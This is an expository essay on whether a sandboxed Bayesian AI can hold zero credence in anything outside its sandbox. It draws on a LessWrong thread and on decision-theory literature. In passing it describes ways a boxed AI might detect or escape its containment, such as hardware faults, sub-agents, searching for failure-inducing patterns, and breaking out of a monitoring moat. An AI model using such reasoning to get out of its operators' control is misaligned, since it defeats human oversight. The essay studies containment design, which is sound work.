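# Can an agent be given a prior with zero credence in the outside world?

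## What would it mean for an agent to give the outside world zero credence?

A Bayesian agent is an idealised decision-maker that holds its beliefs as probabilities, revises them by a fixed rule given new evidence, and takes the action with the best expected result. Philosophers use such agents to study what rational belief requires, and computer scientists use them as a mathematical model of very capable artificial intelligence (AI). An agent's prior is the set of beliefs it holds before seeing any evidence. The designer of an artificial agent chooses its prior, and could choose one that gives some possibilities zero probability.

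A designer might want an agent to rule out the existence of the outside world. Suppose the agent runs inside a sandbox, a closed environment that may be a physical enclosure or a simulation. The outside world is everything beyond the sandbox, including the computer that runs it and the people who built it. The designer hopes that if the agent's prior gives probability exactly 0 to the existence of anything outside, the agent will never make plans about it, and people could then use the agent to solve hard problems without fearing what it might do to them.

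### How a Bayesian agent works

The agent picks an action, the environment returns an observation and a reward (a number that measures how well the agent is doing at its goal), and the cycle repeats. A hypothesis is a complete description of one possible environment. It gives a probability to every possible next observation after every possible sequence of earlier actions and observations. The agent does not know which hypothesis is true. *A Monte Carlo AIXI Approximation* (2009) lists three things the agent needs to deal with this uncertainty: a class of possible environments (the hypothesis class), a starting weight for each (the prior), and a rule for changing the weights as experience accumulates. The weights after some evidence are the posterior, and the weight on a hypothesis at any moment is the agent's credence in it.

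The rule for changing the weights is Bayes' rule. Let w(ν) be the prior credence in a hypothesis ν, and let ν(h) be the probability that ν gave to the observations in the history h, taking the agent's own actions as fixed. Then the posterior credence is

w(ν | h) = w(ν) × ν(h) / ξ(h)

where ξ(h) is the average of the probabilities that all the hypotheses in the class gave to h, each weighted by its prior. A hypothesis gains credence when it predicted the observations better than this average did, and loses credence when it predicted them worse.

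Suppose a class contains two hypotheses about a blinking light. On the first, the light comes on at every step; on the second, it comes on at random half the time. Each starts with credence 1/2. After one step with the light on, the credences are 2/3 and 1/3, and after ten such steps the first hypothesis has credence of about 0.999. If the light then stays off for one step, the first hypothesis drops to 0, because it assigned that observation probability 0.

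The agent works out how much reward each available plan would collect under each hypothesis, averages those figures using its current credences as weights, and follows the plan with the highest average. Decision theorists call this maximising expected utility. As *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out, maximising under the posterior is equivalent to maximising under the prior conditional on the history, so the agent's conduct depends on its prior, its evidence and its reward. A hypothesis with credence 0 has no weight in the average, so the rewards under it don't affect the choice. A designer who wants the agent to leave the outside world alone is relying on this.

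Zero credence also removes the agent's curiosity about the outside world. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) observes that actions likely to reduce a Bayesian planner's uncertainty help it get more reward in the long run, so it explores without being separately instructed to. An agent whose credence in the outside world is already 0 has no uncertainty to reduce, so it gains nothing by testing whether that world exists.

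The designer of a Bayesian agent can rule out an outside world only through the hypothesis class or the prior. According to *AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of such agents, these are the only free settings in Bayesian induction. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealised and uncomputable agent, considers every computable environment and gives each some weight under a universal prior, usually more to those with shorter programs. In many of these environments, a small simulated world runs on a machine inside a larger one, so AIXI starts with some positive credence in an outside world. A designer who wants zero credence has to depart from AIXI's design and deliberately exclude the true environment. *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) notes that Bayesian agents typically work well only if the true environment is in their hypothesis class.

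### The proposal of March 2011

On 15 March 2011, a user called bentarm started a thread called *The Friendly AI Game* on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI. Players were to propose a goal for a superhuman AI, stated as precisely as possible, and the others were to explain how an AI with that goal would go hideously wrong. A user called cousin_it proposed starting the AI in a sandbox universe, such as the Game of Life, with a prior under which no other universe exists. The proposal expressly ruled out universal priors. The AI's goal would be to spell out the answer to a formally specified question at a set place in the grid. The operators would let it run for many cycles, stop it, and read the answer.

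The Game of Life, which John Conway devised in 1970, is a grid of cells, each alive or dead, that changes in discrete steps. *The Game of Life* (2011) gives the rules: a dead cell with exactly three live neighbours comes alive, a live cell with two or three live neighbours survives, and every other cell is dead at the next step.

Such a universe suits the proposal because its physics can be stated in a sentence, so "this is all there is" might have an exact meaning. The intended prior was "this mathematical structure is all that exists", with no chance of hidden properties, and cousin_it said it could be encoded. A commenter took the prior to be the vaguer claim that whatever the AI observes is everything, which cousin_it said they had no idea how to encode.

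The other players raised these objections:

- A commenter warned that the AI might break out while believing that it was only exploiting odd laws of its own universe, much as people exploit quantum mechanics without supposing that they have left theirs.
- Vladimir_M asked how anyone could stop the AI from forming theories with unobservable variables, some of which might amount to an outside world even if the AI regarded them as a mathematical convenience.
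- Johnicholas imagined a cosmic ray striking the hardware and breaking the rules of the grid, which would give the AI a clue to where it really was.
- A user called wasistdas pointed out that the AI might build further agents that did not share its prior, and that these could discover the truth and overthrow it.

Kaj_Sotala and Wei Dai also doubted the point of the exercise. Kaj_Sotala thought that an AI with no information about the real world would amount to a very good theorem prover, unable to translate a book or find a way to make money. Wei Dai asked why one would not simply run a theorem prover in that case, and added that an AI with probability 1 on a particular universe has no empirical uncertainty left. This is true of cousin_it's version. If the class holds a single, fully specified universe, Bayes' rule changes nothing, and the AI can learn only what follows from rules it already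 has. The defence was that a simulated universe gives "actions" and "utility functions" a precise meaning.

Johnicholas's objection can apply even to an AI that gives the outside world zero credence. The proposal's author, cousin_it, had claimed that such an AI would never come to believe in the outside world, whatever it saw, but later deleted the sentence as unnecessary. The AI in the cosmic-ray story concludes that the Game of Life is much bigger than it had thought, and that most of the grid is simulating another universe. This is still a claim about the Game of Life, so a prior that fixes the rules but leaves the grid's size and contents open will give it some positive credence, which a glitch could then raise. A prior that also fixes the complete starting state, as cousin_it went on to suggest, rules the claim out. As for the glitch itself, cousin_it noted that unreliable hardware threatens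 every AI, and Alexandros proposed computing each cell several times and halting whenever the results disagree. Alexandros also wondered whether the single-universe prior was needed at all.

### Four conditions that look alike

The players were not always discussing the same kind of agent. "It gives the outside world no credence" can describe at least four conditions, which differ in how the agent responds to evidence or questions.

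The most literal reading is that the agent can state the hypothesis that there is an outside world and gives it probability 0. For example, a sandbox agent's hypothesis class might include the environment "this grid is an array in a computer's memory, and an operator can edit the cells". The agent can calculate what it would see if this were true, but it gives the hypothesis no weight and is certain that there is no operator.

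An event with probability 0 can still be possible. If a point is picked at random on a line, each point has probability 0, yet one of them is picked. *An exposition of possibility and probability* (2022) uses cases like this to show that probability 0 and impossibility are different, and that the habit of defining one in terms of the other causes confusion. If the set of possibilities is finite or countable, though, every possibility can be given a positive probability. The agents described above have countable hypothesis classes, so a hypothesis has zero prior probability only because a designer chose to give it zero.

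Alternatively, the hypothesis may be missing from the class. If an agent's class consists only of rules for updating a grid, no member describes an operator editing cells, so there is no such hypothesis to give a weight to, even a weight of 0. Cousin_it's agent, which has one mathematical structure and no alternatives, is an extreme example. The definition in *A Monte Carlo AIXI Approximation* requires a positive weight for every member of the class, so the only way to exclude a hypothesis is to leave it out. An agent that gives the operator hypothesis zero weight makes the same forecasts and choices as an agent without it wherever Bayes' rule applies, because a term with weight 0 adds nothing to the average ξ(h). But a hypothesis stored at weight 0, unlike a missing one, is still available for a programmer to reweight or for the agent to simulate.

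A very small positive credence may act much like zero in daily operation, but enough evidence can raise it. Suppose the agent gives the operator hypothesis a credence of one in a trillion, then sees odd changes in the grid, each a thousand times more probable if there is an operator than if there is not. After four changes the two possibilities are equally likely, and after six the odds favor an operator by a million to one. Until then, the tiny credence hardly affects the agent's choices, provided that rewards are bounded, as they are in *On the Computability of AIXI*. Without bounds, a large enough reward outside the sandbox could outweigh its low probability. A designer might also pick a credence so small that no feasible run of the sandbox could supply the evidence to lift it. That prior would be dogmatic in practice, but it would not be a zero prior.

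Finally, the agent may have no concept of the outside world. Economists call this unawareness, which *Unawareness* (Schipper 2014), a survey of the field, defines as a lack of conception rather than a lack of information. In the sandbox, the agent's internal language would have words for cells, patterns and steps but could not express "computer", "operator" or "another universe". The agent would not deny that there is an operator, because it would never have had the thought.

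Asking an agent about a possibility is the best way to tell whether it was unaware of that possibility or gave it zero probability. *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness* (2025) considers someone who receives a message of the form "Have you considered that…?" If she already gave the possibility probability 0, the message carries no information and should not change her certainty. If she was unaware of it, she now realises that she had overlooked something, and she may reassess everything. Suppose the operators write into the grid the question whether anything exists beyond it. The agent with a zero prior carries on as before, while the unaware agent now considers the possibility, although nobody has shown it any evidence. Unawareness is therefore a fragile protection. Johnicholas remarked in the thread that the AI's own goal carries information about the real world, and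 an unaware agent might well pick up the missing concept from there.

An agent's choices can also distinguish unawareness from certainty that there is no outside world. Decision theorists call an event null for an agent if what would happen in that event makes no difference to the agent's choices. Schipper (2011), in *Awareness-Dependent Subjective Expected Utility*, finds that an agent is unaware of an event exactly when its choices show both the event and its negation to be null. An agent certain that there is no outside world fails this condition because the negation is not null for it. It would pay almost a dollar for a ticket worth a dollar if there is no outside world. The test is awkward to run, since explaining the ticket to an unaware agent would make it aware. Schipper also describes an "impersonal" form of expected utility that lets an outside modeller match the unaware agent's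 choices exactly while giving probability 0 to certain sets of states.

Numerical ratings alone don't reveal the distinction in people either. *Shades of Zero* (2025) reports experiments in which participants reliably sorted impossible events from inconceivable ones. But when they rated the events' likelihood from 0 to 100, impossible events averaged 5.0 and inconceivable ones 4.2, with no detectable difference between them. Merely improbable events averaged 45.6. This counts against the idea that inconceivable events are just impossible events with an even lower probability, though it does not prove a difference in kind.

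An agent that becomes aware of a new possibility also needs a rule for assigning it credence. Bayes' rule does not provide one, because the agent has no earlier credence to revise. One candidate is "reverse" Bayesianism. *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility* (2024) explains that this rule preserves the relative likelihoods of the things already known. A sandbox agent that thought one rule for the grid was twice as probable as another would still think so after assigning some credence to an operator. Preserving that ratio does not determine how much credence the operator should get.

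*Standard State Space Models of Unawareness (Extended Abstract)* (2016) distinguishes two forms of unawareness, failing to attend to something and lacking the concepts to think of it. Its example of the first is Inspector Gregory in the Sherlock Holmes story, who has not considered that the dog did nothing in the night but understands at once when Holmes mentions it. A sandbox agent that knows what a computer is but has never wondered whether it runs on one is in the same position, and a single hint would be enough to make it consider the possibility. If the agent lacked the concept of a computer, the operators would have to supply the vocabulary before a hint could work.

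Being unable to believe in an outside world needs to be treated separately from being unable to think of one. *A partial-state space model of unawareness* (2024) shows the problem with defining an agent as unaware of something if it does not believe it and does not believe that it does not believe it. Suppose an agent cannot believe in an outside world under any circumstances. Then "this agent does not believe in an outside world" is true in every possible state, so the formal model treats it as the same event as a trivial truth. The agent believes trivial truths, so it believes that it does not believe in an outside world. The definition therefore classes it as aware of an outside world, even if it has no such concept. An agent with a fixed hypothesis class could learn to read and write sentences about operators and computers and still have no hypothesis in which any of them exist.

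## What happens when evidence arrives for something given zero probability?

An agent that gives the outside world zero credence may still encounter evidence for it. If at least one of the agent's other hypotheses gave that evidence a positive probability, Bayes' rule keeps the probability of the outside world at exactly 0, however well it would explain the evidence. If every other hypothesis also gave the evidence probability 0, Bayes' rule is undefined, and the agent needs another rule for updating, which may assign the outside world a positive probability.

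### Evidence that the other hypotheses allow

Let o be the hypothesis that an operator outside the sandbox is influencing what happens inside it. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior w(o) by o(h) and divides the product by ξ(h). If w(o) is 0 and ξ(h) is positive, the result is 0, even if o predicted every observation with certainty. Each later update starts from 0 and so gives 0 again. Arbital's *Empirical probabilities are not exactly 0 or 1* explains this using the logarithm of the odds. On that scale, a probability of 0 is at minus infinity and an ordinary observation moves a hypothesis only a finite distance, so only infinitely strong evidence could raise the probability above 0.

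The credence that the operator would have gained goes to the other hypotheses. Compare an ordinary agent, which has some positive credence in o, with a second agent that differs only in having o set to 0 and its other priors scaled up to sum to 1. The second agent's credence in a surviving hypothesis ν is w(ν) × ν(h), divided by the sum of those products over the survivors alone (the scaling factor cancels). Dividing top and bottom by ξ(h) turns this into

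w(ν | h) / (1 − w(o | h))

where both terms are the ordinary agent's posteriors. The survivors therefore divide the operator's share in proportion to w(ν) × ν(h), which is prior credence times predictive success. If two of them started level and one made the evidence ten times more probable than the other did, it gets ten times as much of the share.

Suppose a lamp in the sandbox, which is either on or off at each step, flashes a pattern 20 steps long. The agent considers three explanations. If the lamp is flickering at random, the probability of this pattern is 2^-20, or about one in a million. If the lamp is controlled by a hidden process inside the sandbox that tends to produce regular patterns, the probability is 10^-4. If an operator is trying to attract attention, the probability is 1/2.

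| | Noise | Hidden process inside | Operator outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the pattern | 2^-20 | 10^-4 | 0.5 |
| Prior, operator allowed | 0.70 | 0.29 | 0.01 |
| Posterior, operator allowed | 0.0001 | 0.006 | 0.994 |
| Prior, operator at zero | 0.707 | 0.293 | 0 |
| Posterior, operator at zero | 0.023 | 0.977 | 0 |

For the agent that allows an operator, the products of prior and likelihood are about 0.0000007 for noise, 0.000029 for the hidden process and 0.005 for the operator. Its credence in the operator therefore rises from 0.01 to about 0.994, and its credence in the hidden process ends at 0.006. The agent with the zero prior has only the first two products to compare, so it ends with a credence of about 0.98 in the hidden process. Both agents think the hidden process about 43 times more probable than noise, and their credences in it differ only because one of them rules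 out the operator.

More evidence of the same sort increases the disagreement. If the lamp flashes a second pattern with the same three likelihoods, the zero-prior agent's credence in the hidden process rises above 0.999, so it is almost certain that something inside the sandbox is producing the operator's signals.

The exclusion shows up in one number, the probability each agent had given the first pattern. The agent that allowed for an operator had given it an average of about 1 in 200, while the agent with the zero prior had given it about 1 in 33,000. A person who predicted events that badly might suspect that they had overlooked an explanation, but a strict Bayesian agent only divides by this probability when it updates. Nothing in its update rule makes it reconsider its hypothesis class when the probability is low.

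### Evidence that every hypothesis rules out

Now suppose the lamp turns blue, but every hypothesis with positive credence allows only white or off. They all gave this observation probability 0, so ξ(h) is 0 and Bayes' rule requires the agent to divide 0 by 0. The agent's whole posterior becomes undefined, including its credences about things unrelated to the lamp. The agent that cousin_it proposed, with a single exactly specified universe in its class, would have the same problem the first time a cell broke the rules of the grid.

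One repair is to change the definition of conditional probability. The usual definition makes the probability of A given B equal to P(A and B) / P(B), which has no value when P(B) is 0. The philosopher Karl Popper and the mathematician Alfréd Rényi took conditional probability as basic instead. As Easwaran (2014), in *Regularity and Hyperreal Credences*, explains, Popper's version keeps only the requirement that

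P(A | B) × P(B) = P(A and B)

When P(B) is 0, this reduces to 0 = 0, which is true for any value of P(A | B). An agent could therefore have an unconditional credence of 0 in the operator and a credence of 0.9 given a blue lamp, without contradicting itself. If it then saw a blue lamp, its credence in the operator would rise to 0.9. Easwaran points out that evidence can raise a claim's credence above zero in this way only if the evidence also had zero credence, so the lamp pattern in the table, which had positive credence, could never do so. The designer would have to choose the agent's conditional credence for the blue lamp and for every other observation that the prior ruled out.

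If a designer avoided this work by making both the operator and the blue lamp strictly impossible for the agent, the result under Popper's axioms would be absurd. On seeing the blue lamp, the agent would be certain both that there is an operator and that there is not. This is because every claim has probability 1 given a contradiction, and Easwaran thinks it natural to extend this to anything the agent regards as impossible.

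*Lexicographic Probabilities and Choice Under Uncertainty* (Blume, Brandenburger and Dekel, 1991) proposes giving the agent a ranked list of probability distributions. Its example is a gambler betting on a die. Her first distribution gives each of the six faces a probability of 1/6, and her second gives each of the twelve edges 1/12. She thinks the die is infinitely less likely to land on an edge than on a face, but she hasn't ruled it out. She compares bets using the first distribution and uses the second only to break ties. If she learns that the die didn't land on a face, she discards the first distribution and relies on the second. If she learns that it landed on a corner, she needs a third distribution that covers the eight corners, because the first two give corners zero probability.

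A designer who built the sandbox agent this way would have to decide what goes second on its list, which might be more explanations from inside the sandbox or might be the operator. To guarantee that the agent can update on any event, Blume and colleagues add an axiom that gives every possible state positive probability at some level. Under this axiom, the operator must appear somewhere on the list if it is among the states the agent can describe. The operator can then affect the agent's choices even before anything surprising happens, because when two plans earn the same expected reward under the first distribution, the agent compares them under the distributions further down the list.

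Ortoleva (2010), in *Modeling the Change of Paradigm*, allows the agent to replace its prior. His example is an investor who relies on an economic model that gave a financial crisis a very small probability. When the crisis comes, she suspects that she chose the wrong model, so she doesn't just update within it. Formally, the agent has several candidate priors, a credence in each (a "prior over priors"), and a threshold. It starts by using only the most credible candidate. If that prior gave the news a probability above the threshold, the agent applies Bayes' rule as usual. Otherwise, it updates its credences in the candidates on the news and adopts the one that is now most credible.

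An agent of this kind could abandon the zero prior because of the lamp pattern, even without a blue lamp. Suppose it is choosing between the two priors in the table, and starts with credence 0.99 in the one that gives the operator zero and 0.01 in the other. The prior in use gave the pattern a probability of about 1 in 33,000, which is below the agent's threshold of 1 in 10,000, so the agent reconsiders. Its credence falls to about 0.37 in the first prior and rises to about 0.63 in the second, so it switches. It then applies Bayes' rule to its new prior and ends with a credence of 0.994 in the operator. If it had started with a credence of 0.001 in the second prior, it would have kept the first and continued to believe in the hidden process.

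With a threshold of 0, Ortoleva's agent follows Bayes' rule wherever the rule applies and reconsiders its prior only after seeing evidence it had given probability 0. His model still requires every event to have positive probability under at least one candidate prior. This has the same effect as the axiom about dice. If the agent can describe an operator, at least one of its candidate priors must allow for one. The designer can make that prior very unlikely to be chosen, but can't leave it out.

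One objection to changing priors is that an agent that departs from Bayes' rule can be vulnerable to a Dutch book, a set of bets that it accepts one by one but that together guarantee a loss. Weinstein (2010), in *A Bayesian Foundation for Classical Hypothesis Testing*, finds that an agent that almost always follows Bayes' rule and rarely changes its model is vulnerable only to small Dutch books. The risk of a Dutch book is therefore a weak reason to keep a prior that has failed.

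A designer who wants the zero to last would do better to ensure that no repair is ever needed. If the agent's sensors can register only a fixed, finite set of signals, the designer can include a noise hypothesis that gives every possible sequence of signals some positive probability, including sequences with blue lamps. Then ξ(h) is never 0, Bayes' rule always applies, and the operator's probability stays at 0 as long as the agent follows the rule. The drawback is that the agent will attribute anything it can't otherwise explain to chance or a hidden process.

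### Whether a rational agent may use zeros

Such an agent gives every possible body of evidence a positive probability, but gives some hypotheses zero probability. In a blog post, Pruss (2021) argues that scientific hypotheses need positive probability too, because they ought to be confirmable. If the theory of relativity, for example, starts at zero, no evidence with positive probability can ever confirm it. He adds that confirmability takes much more than a non-zero probability, since a credence could still be too small for any feasible evidence to confirm the hypothesis.

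The statistician Dennis Lindley objected to zero probabilities for a similar reason. His "Cromwell's rule", as stated in Understanding Uncertainty's *Cromwell's Law*, forbids giving an event probability 0 unless logic shows it to be false, or probability 1 unless logic shows it to be true. The name comes from Oliver Cromwell's appeal to the Church of Scotland to "think it possible you may be mistaken". In a passage quoted in Statistics How To's *Cromwell's Rule*, Lindley recommends keeping "a little probability for the moon being made of green cheese". He says one in a million is enough, but a person who gave it zero probability would be unmoved by an army of astronauts bringing back samples of the cheese. In the sandbox, a credence of one in a million in the operator would rise to about 0.99 after two lamp patterns.

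Philosophers call the general requirement regularity. Hájek states it in *Staying Regular?* as the condition that if X is possible, then the probability of X is positive. John Kemeny and Abner Shimony defended it in 1955 with an argument about betting, and *The Dutch Book Argument for Regularity* (2018) makes the same kind of argument. An agent with zero credence in an operator considers $0 a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if there is one. It will therefore give such tickets away, although it gains nothing by doing so and could lose $1 on each.

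Easwaran replies that the argument wrongly assumes an agent must be willing to accept any bet whose expected value is exactly 0. An agent may reasonably refuse to give the ticket away because it sees a way to lose by doing so and no way to win. Without that assumption, the argument shows only that credences must not fall below 0. This reply works for an agent that still regards the operator as possible. But an agent with no operator in its hypothesis class sees no way to lose by giving the ticket away, so it has no reason to keep it.

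The philosopher David Lewis gave a reason closer to Lindley's. Someone who starts with a zero credence and learns by Bayes' rule, he wrote, "would stubbornly refuse to believe some propositions no matter what the evidence". Timothy Williamson, another philosopher, used a similar argument to reject the Bayesian picture of probability. Easwaran answers Lewis with a dilemma. If an agent can learn things that had zero credence, then a suitable account of conditional probability lets it come to believe other things that had zero credence. If it can't ever learn such things, then not believing them isn't stubborn.

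The main argument for permitting zeros is that some infinite sets of possibilities make them unavoidable, as with the point picked at random on a line. At most n mutually exclusive possibilities can each have a probability of 1/n or more, so only countably many can have positive probability, and a line has uncountably many points. Easwaran's more realistic example is a scientist's credence that a physical constant has one exact value within a continuous range.

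Lewis and Brian Skyrms hoped to save regularity with infinitesimals, numbers greater than 0 but smaller than every positive real number. In Williamson's objection, which Easwaran presents, two fair coins are tossed once a second forever, with the first coin starting one second earlier. Let p be the probability that the first coin always lands heads. The second coin should also have probability p of always landing heads, since it faces the same kind of sequence. After its opening toss, the first coin's tosses match the second coin's second by second, so they should also have probability p of all being heads. But the first coin must land heads on its opening toss too, which has probability 1/2, so p equals half of p and must be 0. A defender of infinitesimals can deny one of the two equalities, as Ruth Weintraub does.

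Other results make it even harder to avoid zero probabilities. *Probability, Regularity, and Cardinality* (2022) presents a proof, based on the sizes of infinite sets, that no regular assignment is possible on a large enough domain, even with infinitesimals.

Hájek proves in *What Conditional Probability Could Not Be* that every probability assignment has uncountably many "trouble spots", which are genuine possibilities with zero, infinitesimal, vague or no probability.

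### A zero that a designer chose

None of these arguments requires the sandbox agent to assign zero probability to the operator hypothesis, because the agent's hypothesis class is countable. Pruss (2021) argues similarly in *A Classical Way Forward for the Regularity and Normalization Problems* that infinite sequences of coin tosses don't come up in scientific practice, and that in the cases that do, one can choose an ordinary probability measure that preserves "enough" regularity.

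Easwaran's defence against the charge of stubbornness doesn't apply here either. It suits claims such as that a physical constant has one exact value, which no ordinary measurement could single out. But ordinary evidence can strongly favour the claim that there is an operator. The lamp pattern is 5,000 times more probable if there is an operator than if there is a hidden process, so an agent that began with a credence of 0.01 in an operator would end up almost certain of one. An agent whose credence stays at 0 after seeing the pattern is stubborn in Lewis's sense.

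Replacing the zero with an infinitesimal would satisfy regularity but make the agent no more open to evidence. The lamp pattern would multiply an infinitesimal credence in the operator by about 17,000, and the result would still be infinitesimal. Easwaran shows that, in general, only evidence that itself had an infinitesimal or zero probability can raise an infinitesimal credence to an ordinary one.

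The designer may not mind this, because Cromwell's rule is advice for people who want their beliefs to follow the truth, and the designer wants an agent whose beliefs the astronauts would not change. But the designer then needs the agent to keep using Bayes' rule after its predictions have failed badly. At that point Lindley would tell it to doubt its prior, and in Ortoleva's model it would look for another.

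## Can "nothing exists outside the sandbox" be written into a prior?

A designer can write "nothing exists outside the sandbox" into a prior by specifying the entire sandbox in advance, but then the agent has nothing to learn from observation. It is much harder to write a prior that lets the agent learn what the sandbox is like without ever believing in anything outside it. To do that, the designer needs a way to tell which hypotheses contain an outside world.

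Cousin_it's prior in *The Friendly AI Game* is "this mathematical structure is all that exists". A programmer can write down such a structure, for example Conway's rules plus a starting pattern, and give it probability 1. Cousin_it could not encode another version, "the universe I observe is all that exists". That version identifies the universe by the agent's observations, which fit many structures at once. If a grid has obeyed Conway's rules for 10,000 steps, it may obey them forever, its rules may change at step 20,000, or it may be running on a computer whose owner will interfere at step 20,000. The prior would have to allow the first two possibilities and exclude the computer, so the designer would have to say exactly what makes the computer different.

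### A prior that contains one universe

Suppose the designer fixes the rules and the complete starting pattern. Cousin_it suggested a grid that is empty apart from the AI's machinery, so the description is short even if the grid is enormous. Every later state of the grid, including everything the agent will do, then follows from what the agent already knows.

An earlier post by cousin_it, *What a reduction of "could" could look like*, shows how such an agent could still make choices. A world program calls an agent program and returns a score, and the agent can read the source code of both. The agent searches for proofs, up to a fixed length, of statements of the form "if I output A, the score is U". It then outputs the action with the highest proven score. If going left scores 5 and going right scores 1,000, the agent proves both facts and goes right.

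In logic, an "if" statement with a false condition is true. The agent is deterministic and was never going to go left, so "If I go left, the score is a million" is true. But the agent can't prove it. If it did, it would go left and score 5, so its proof system would have proved a falsehood. *Controlling Constant Programs*, a related post from September 2010, describes the agent as controlling a program that has no inputs, even though the program's output is already determined.

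Searching through proofs like this is far too slow to be practical, as cousin_it acknowledged. A practical agent would have to guess at mathematics it can't prove, and being certain about its universe would not make those guesses good. A commenter on the post gives an example in which action 1 would score 1,000 and action 2 would score 5. The agent has credence 0.99 in "if I take action 1, the score is 1" and in "if I take action 2, the score is 5", so it takes action 2. Both statements are then true, the first because the agent never took action 1, so checking the agent's beliefs against what happened would not reveal its mistake.

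The operators can't hold a conversation with this agent either. Typing a second question into the grid would change the cells in a way that the rules and the starting pattern don't allow. They have to put each question into the starting pattern or the goal, let the run finish, and start again with a new prior for the next question.

### Why not use a theorem prover?

Since the agent learns nothing from observation, it can answer only questions that someone has stated formally. When Kaj_Sotala asked what use that would be, cousin_it pointed to the LessWrong discussion *Asking Precise Questions*. It describes a hypothetical box as smart as a million Einsteins working together for a century on each question. The user gives the box a program that scores possible answers, and the box looks for the answer with the highest score. The user therefore has to ask for the settings of ten parameters that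 best explain the data instead of asking the box to "analyze the result of this experiment", and for a program that beats a particular Go program with a given handicap instead of one that plays Go well.

Cousin_it wanted to ask the box for a fast algorithm for SAT, the problem of deciding whether any assignment of true and false makes a logical formula true, or, if none existed, for a small, fast program that finds short formal proofs of important theorems. One commenter warned that the proofs might be incomprehensible. Another recalled that an automated system had largely produced the first proof of the Robbins conjecture, a problem in algebra, and that it took about two years for someone to understand the proof well enough to explain it to other people. One commenter suggested protein folding and plasma containment as practical uses, but another replied that people could not yet describe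 the physical systems well enough to state many of the major problems precisely.

Those examples show that formal questions can be valuable, but not why the solver should live in a simulated universe. Cousin_it argued that an AI there could improve itself and so become more powerful than the theorem provers of the day. Wei Dai replied that a theorem prover could also do this, by writing a provably better theorem prover and handing control to it. He added that an AI in a simulated universe could create things there that people would consider bad.

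Cousin_it's remaining defence is that a simulated universe makes actions and goals precise. The agent can have a complete description of itself as part of that universe and a goal that refers to its states. Cousin_it found this more elegant than limiting the AI to actions such as writing its own successor. This may well be a better way to define an agent, but it doesn't let the agent answer any question that a theorem prover could not, so Wei Dai's objection still applies for anyone who only wants the answers.

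### When the hardware makes a mistake

If this agent noticed a hardware fault, its beliefs would become undefined, because its prior gave that event probability 0. Alexandros's safeguard was to compute each cell n times, with n as large as necessary, and halt if the results disagreed.

Suppose n is 3 and each computation of a cell has an independent 10^-6 probability of being wrong. A cell has only two possible states, so if all three results are wrong, they agree and nobody detects the error. The probability of this is 10^-18 per cell-step (one update of one cell), so the expected number of undetected errors over 10^15 cell-steps is 0.001.

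However, the run would almost certainly halt long before then. In about three of every million cell-steps, at least one of the three results is wrong, and any disagreement stops the machine. A grid of 1,000 by 1,000 cells would have about a 95% chance of halting at its first step. Raising n makes halting more likely, because each extra copy adds another chance of disagreement.

It would be better to recompute a cell whenever its results disagree, and continue once they match. This takes very little extra time and keeps the rate of undetected errors at about 10^-18. A majority vote would also keep the run going, but two wrong results out of three would be enough to corrupt a cell, which would happen about 3,000 times in 10^15 cell-steps.

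These calculations multiply the probabilities of separate faults, which is correct only if the faults are independent. Three copies of a computation often share a cause of failure. They may run the same faulty code, read the same corrupted record of the previous step, or lose power at the same moment. The circuit that compares the results can fail too. If only one fault in a billion affects all three copies in the same way, the rate of undetected errors is 10^-15 per cell-step. The expected number of such errors over the run is then 1 instead of 0.001, and adding more copies of the same kind won't reduce it. The agent also influences which patterns the hardware processes. If a particular pattern makes the hardware fail, all three copies will encounter it, and an agent that searches through many patterns might find it.

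Alexandros also suggested running the sandbox inside a larger simulated "moat" universe, and shutting everything down if anything changed in the parts of the moat that weren't running the sandbox. This could catch an AI that had broken into the moat, but not a fault in the real machine that changed a cell of the sandbox without changing the rest of the moat.

Alternatively, the designer can keep Bayes' rule working with a noise hypothesis, in which each cell has a small chance of breaking the rules at every step. But this gives up cousin_it's requirement that there be no chance of "weird properties". The agent also has some empirical uncertainty, because it has to work out which cells have failed.

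### Deleting the programs that contain an outside world

An agent that has to learn the rules of its universe needs many hypotheses. Suppose the designer starts with every program that takes the agent's actions and predicts its observations, as AIXI does, and tries to delete those that contain an outside world. One program runs Conway's rules on a starting pattern. A second simulates a planet with a computer on it, runs the same grid on that computer, and reports what the grid contains. A third does the same but includes an operator who writes a message into the grid. The designer wants to keep only the first program.

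The designer can't reliably sort all programs by their predictions, for example to delete exactly those that ever predict a message from an operator. This follows from Rice's theorem, proved in 1951. Any property that depends only on what a program computes is undecidable if some programs have it and others don't, which means that no algorithm can give a correct yes or no for every program in finite time.

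The proof relies on Alan Turing's result that no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually halt. Suppose the designer had a perfect checker that could determine whether any given program will ever show an operator's message. For any program M, the designer could build a new program that runs the grid, runs M in the background, and shows an operator's message if and only if M halts. Applying the checker to the new program would then determine whether M halts. No algorithm can do this for every M, so a perfect checker cannot exist. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024) uses the same argument to show that no algorithm can decide, for every AI model, whether its outputs will satisfy a given judge.

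*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) shows that a gatekeeper can detect any program that performs a forbidden action by running it for long enough, but cannot prove by running a program that it never will. A designer who deletes programs only after they perform the action will therefore always have some bad ones left, while one who admits only programs with a checkable proof of safety will exclude some safe ones.

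For any checker that never certifies an unsafe program, Pérez-Acle shows how to build a safe program that the checker can't certify. The program searches for a proof of its own safety that the checker would accept, and performs the forbidden action only if it finds one. Finding one would mean the checker had certified an unsafe program, so the search never succeeds and the program never performs the action. The program is only slightly longer than the checker.

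Ordinary programs are easier to judge. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs of 4 to 24 instructions, of which 1.6% performed the forbidden action. Running each program for eight steps missed 30.2% of the unsafe programs with 24 instructions, but running them for 128 steps or more missed no unsafe programs of any length. Programs that simulate planets would be very different from these random ones, so we can't infer much from these figures about how many outside worlds a short test would miss. But they do suggest that a designer who could accept a few mistakes might not need a perfect checker.

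Even a perfect checker would not solve the problem, because programs with and without an outside world can make identical predictions. Wolpert (2024), in *Implications of computer science theory for the simulation hypothesis*, proves that a universe able to run every program can simulate any universe whose evolution is computable. The plain grid program therefore has counterparts in which a larger world runs the grid and never interferes. A test based only on predictions must treat all these programs alike, so deleting the larger worlds would also delete the plain grid.

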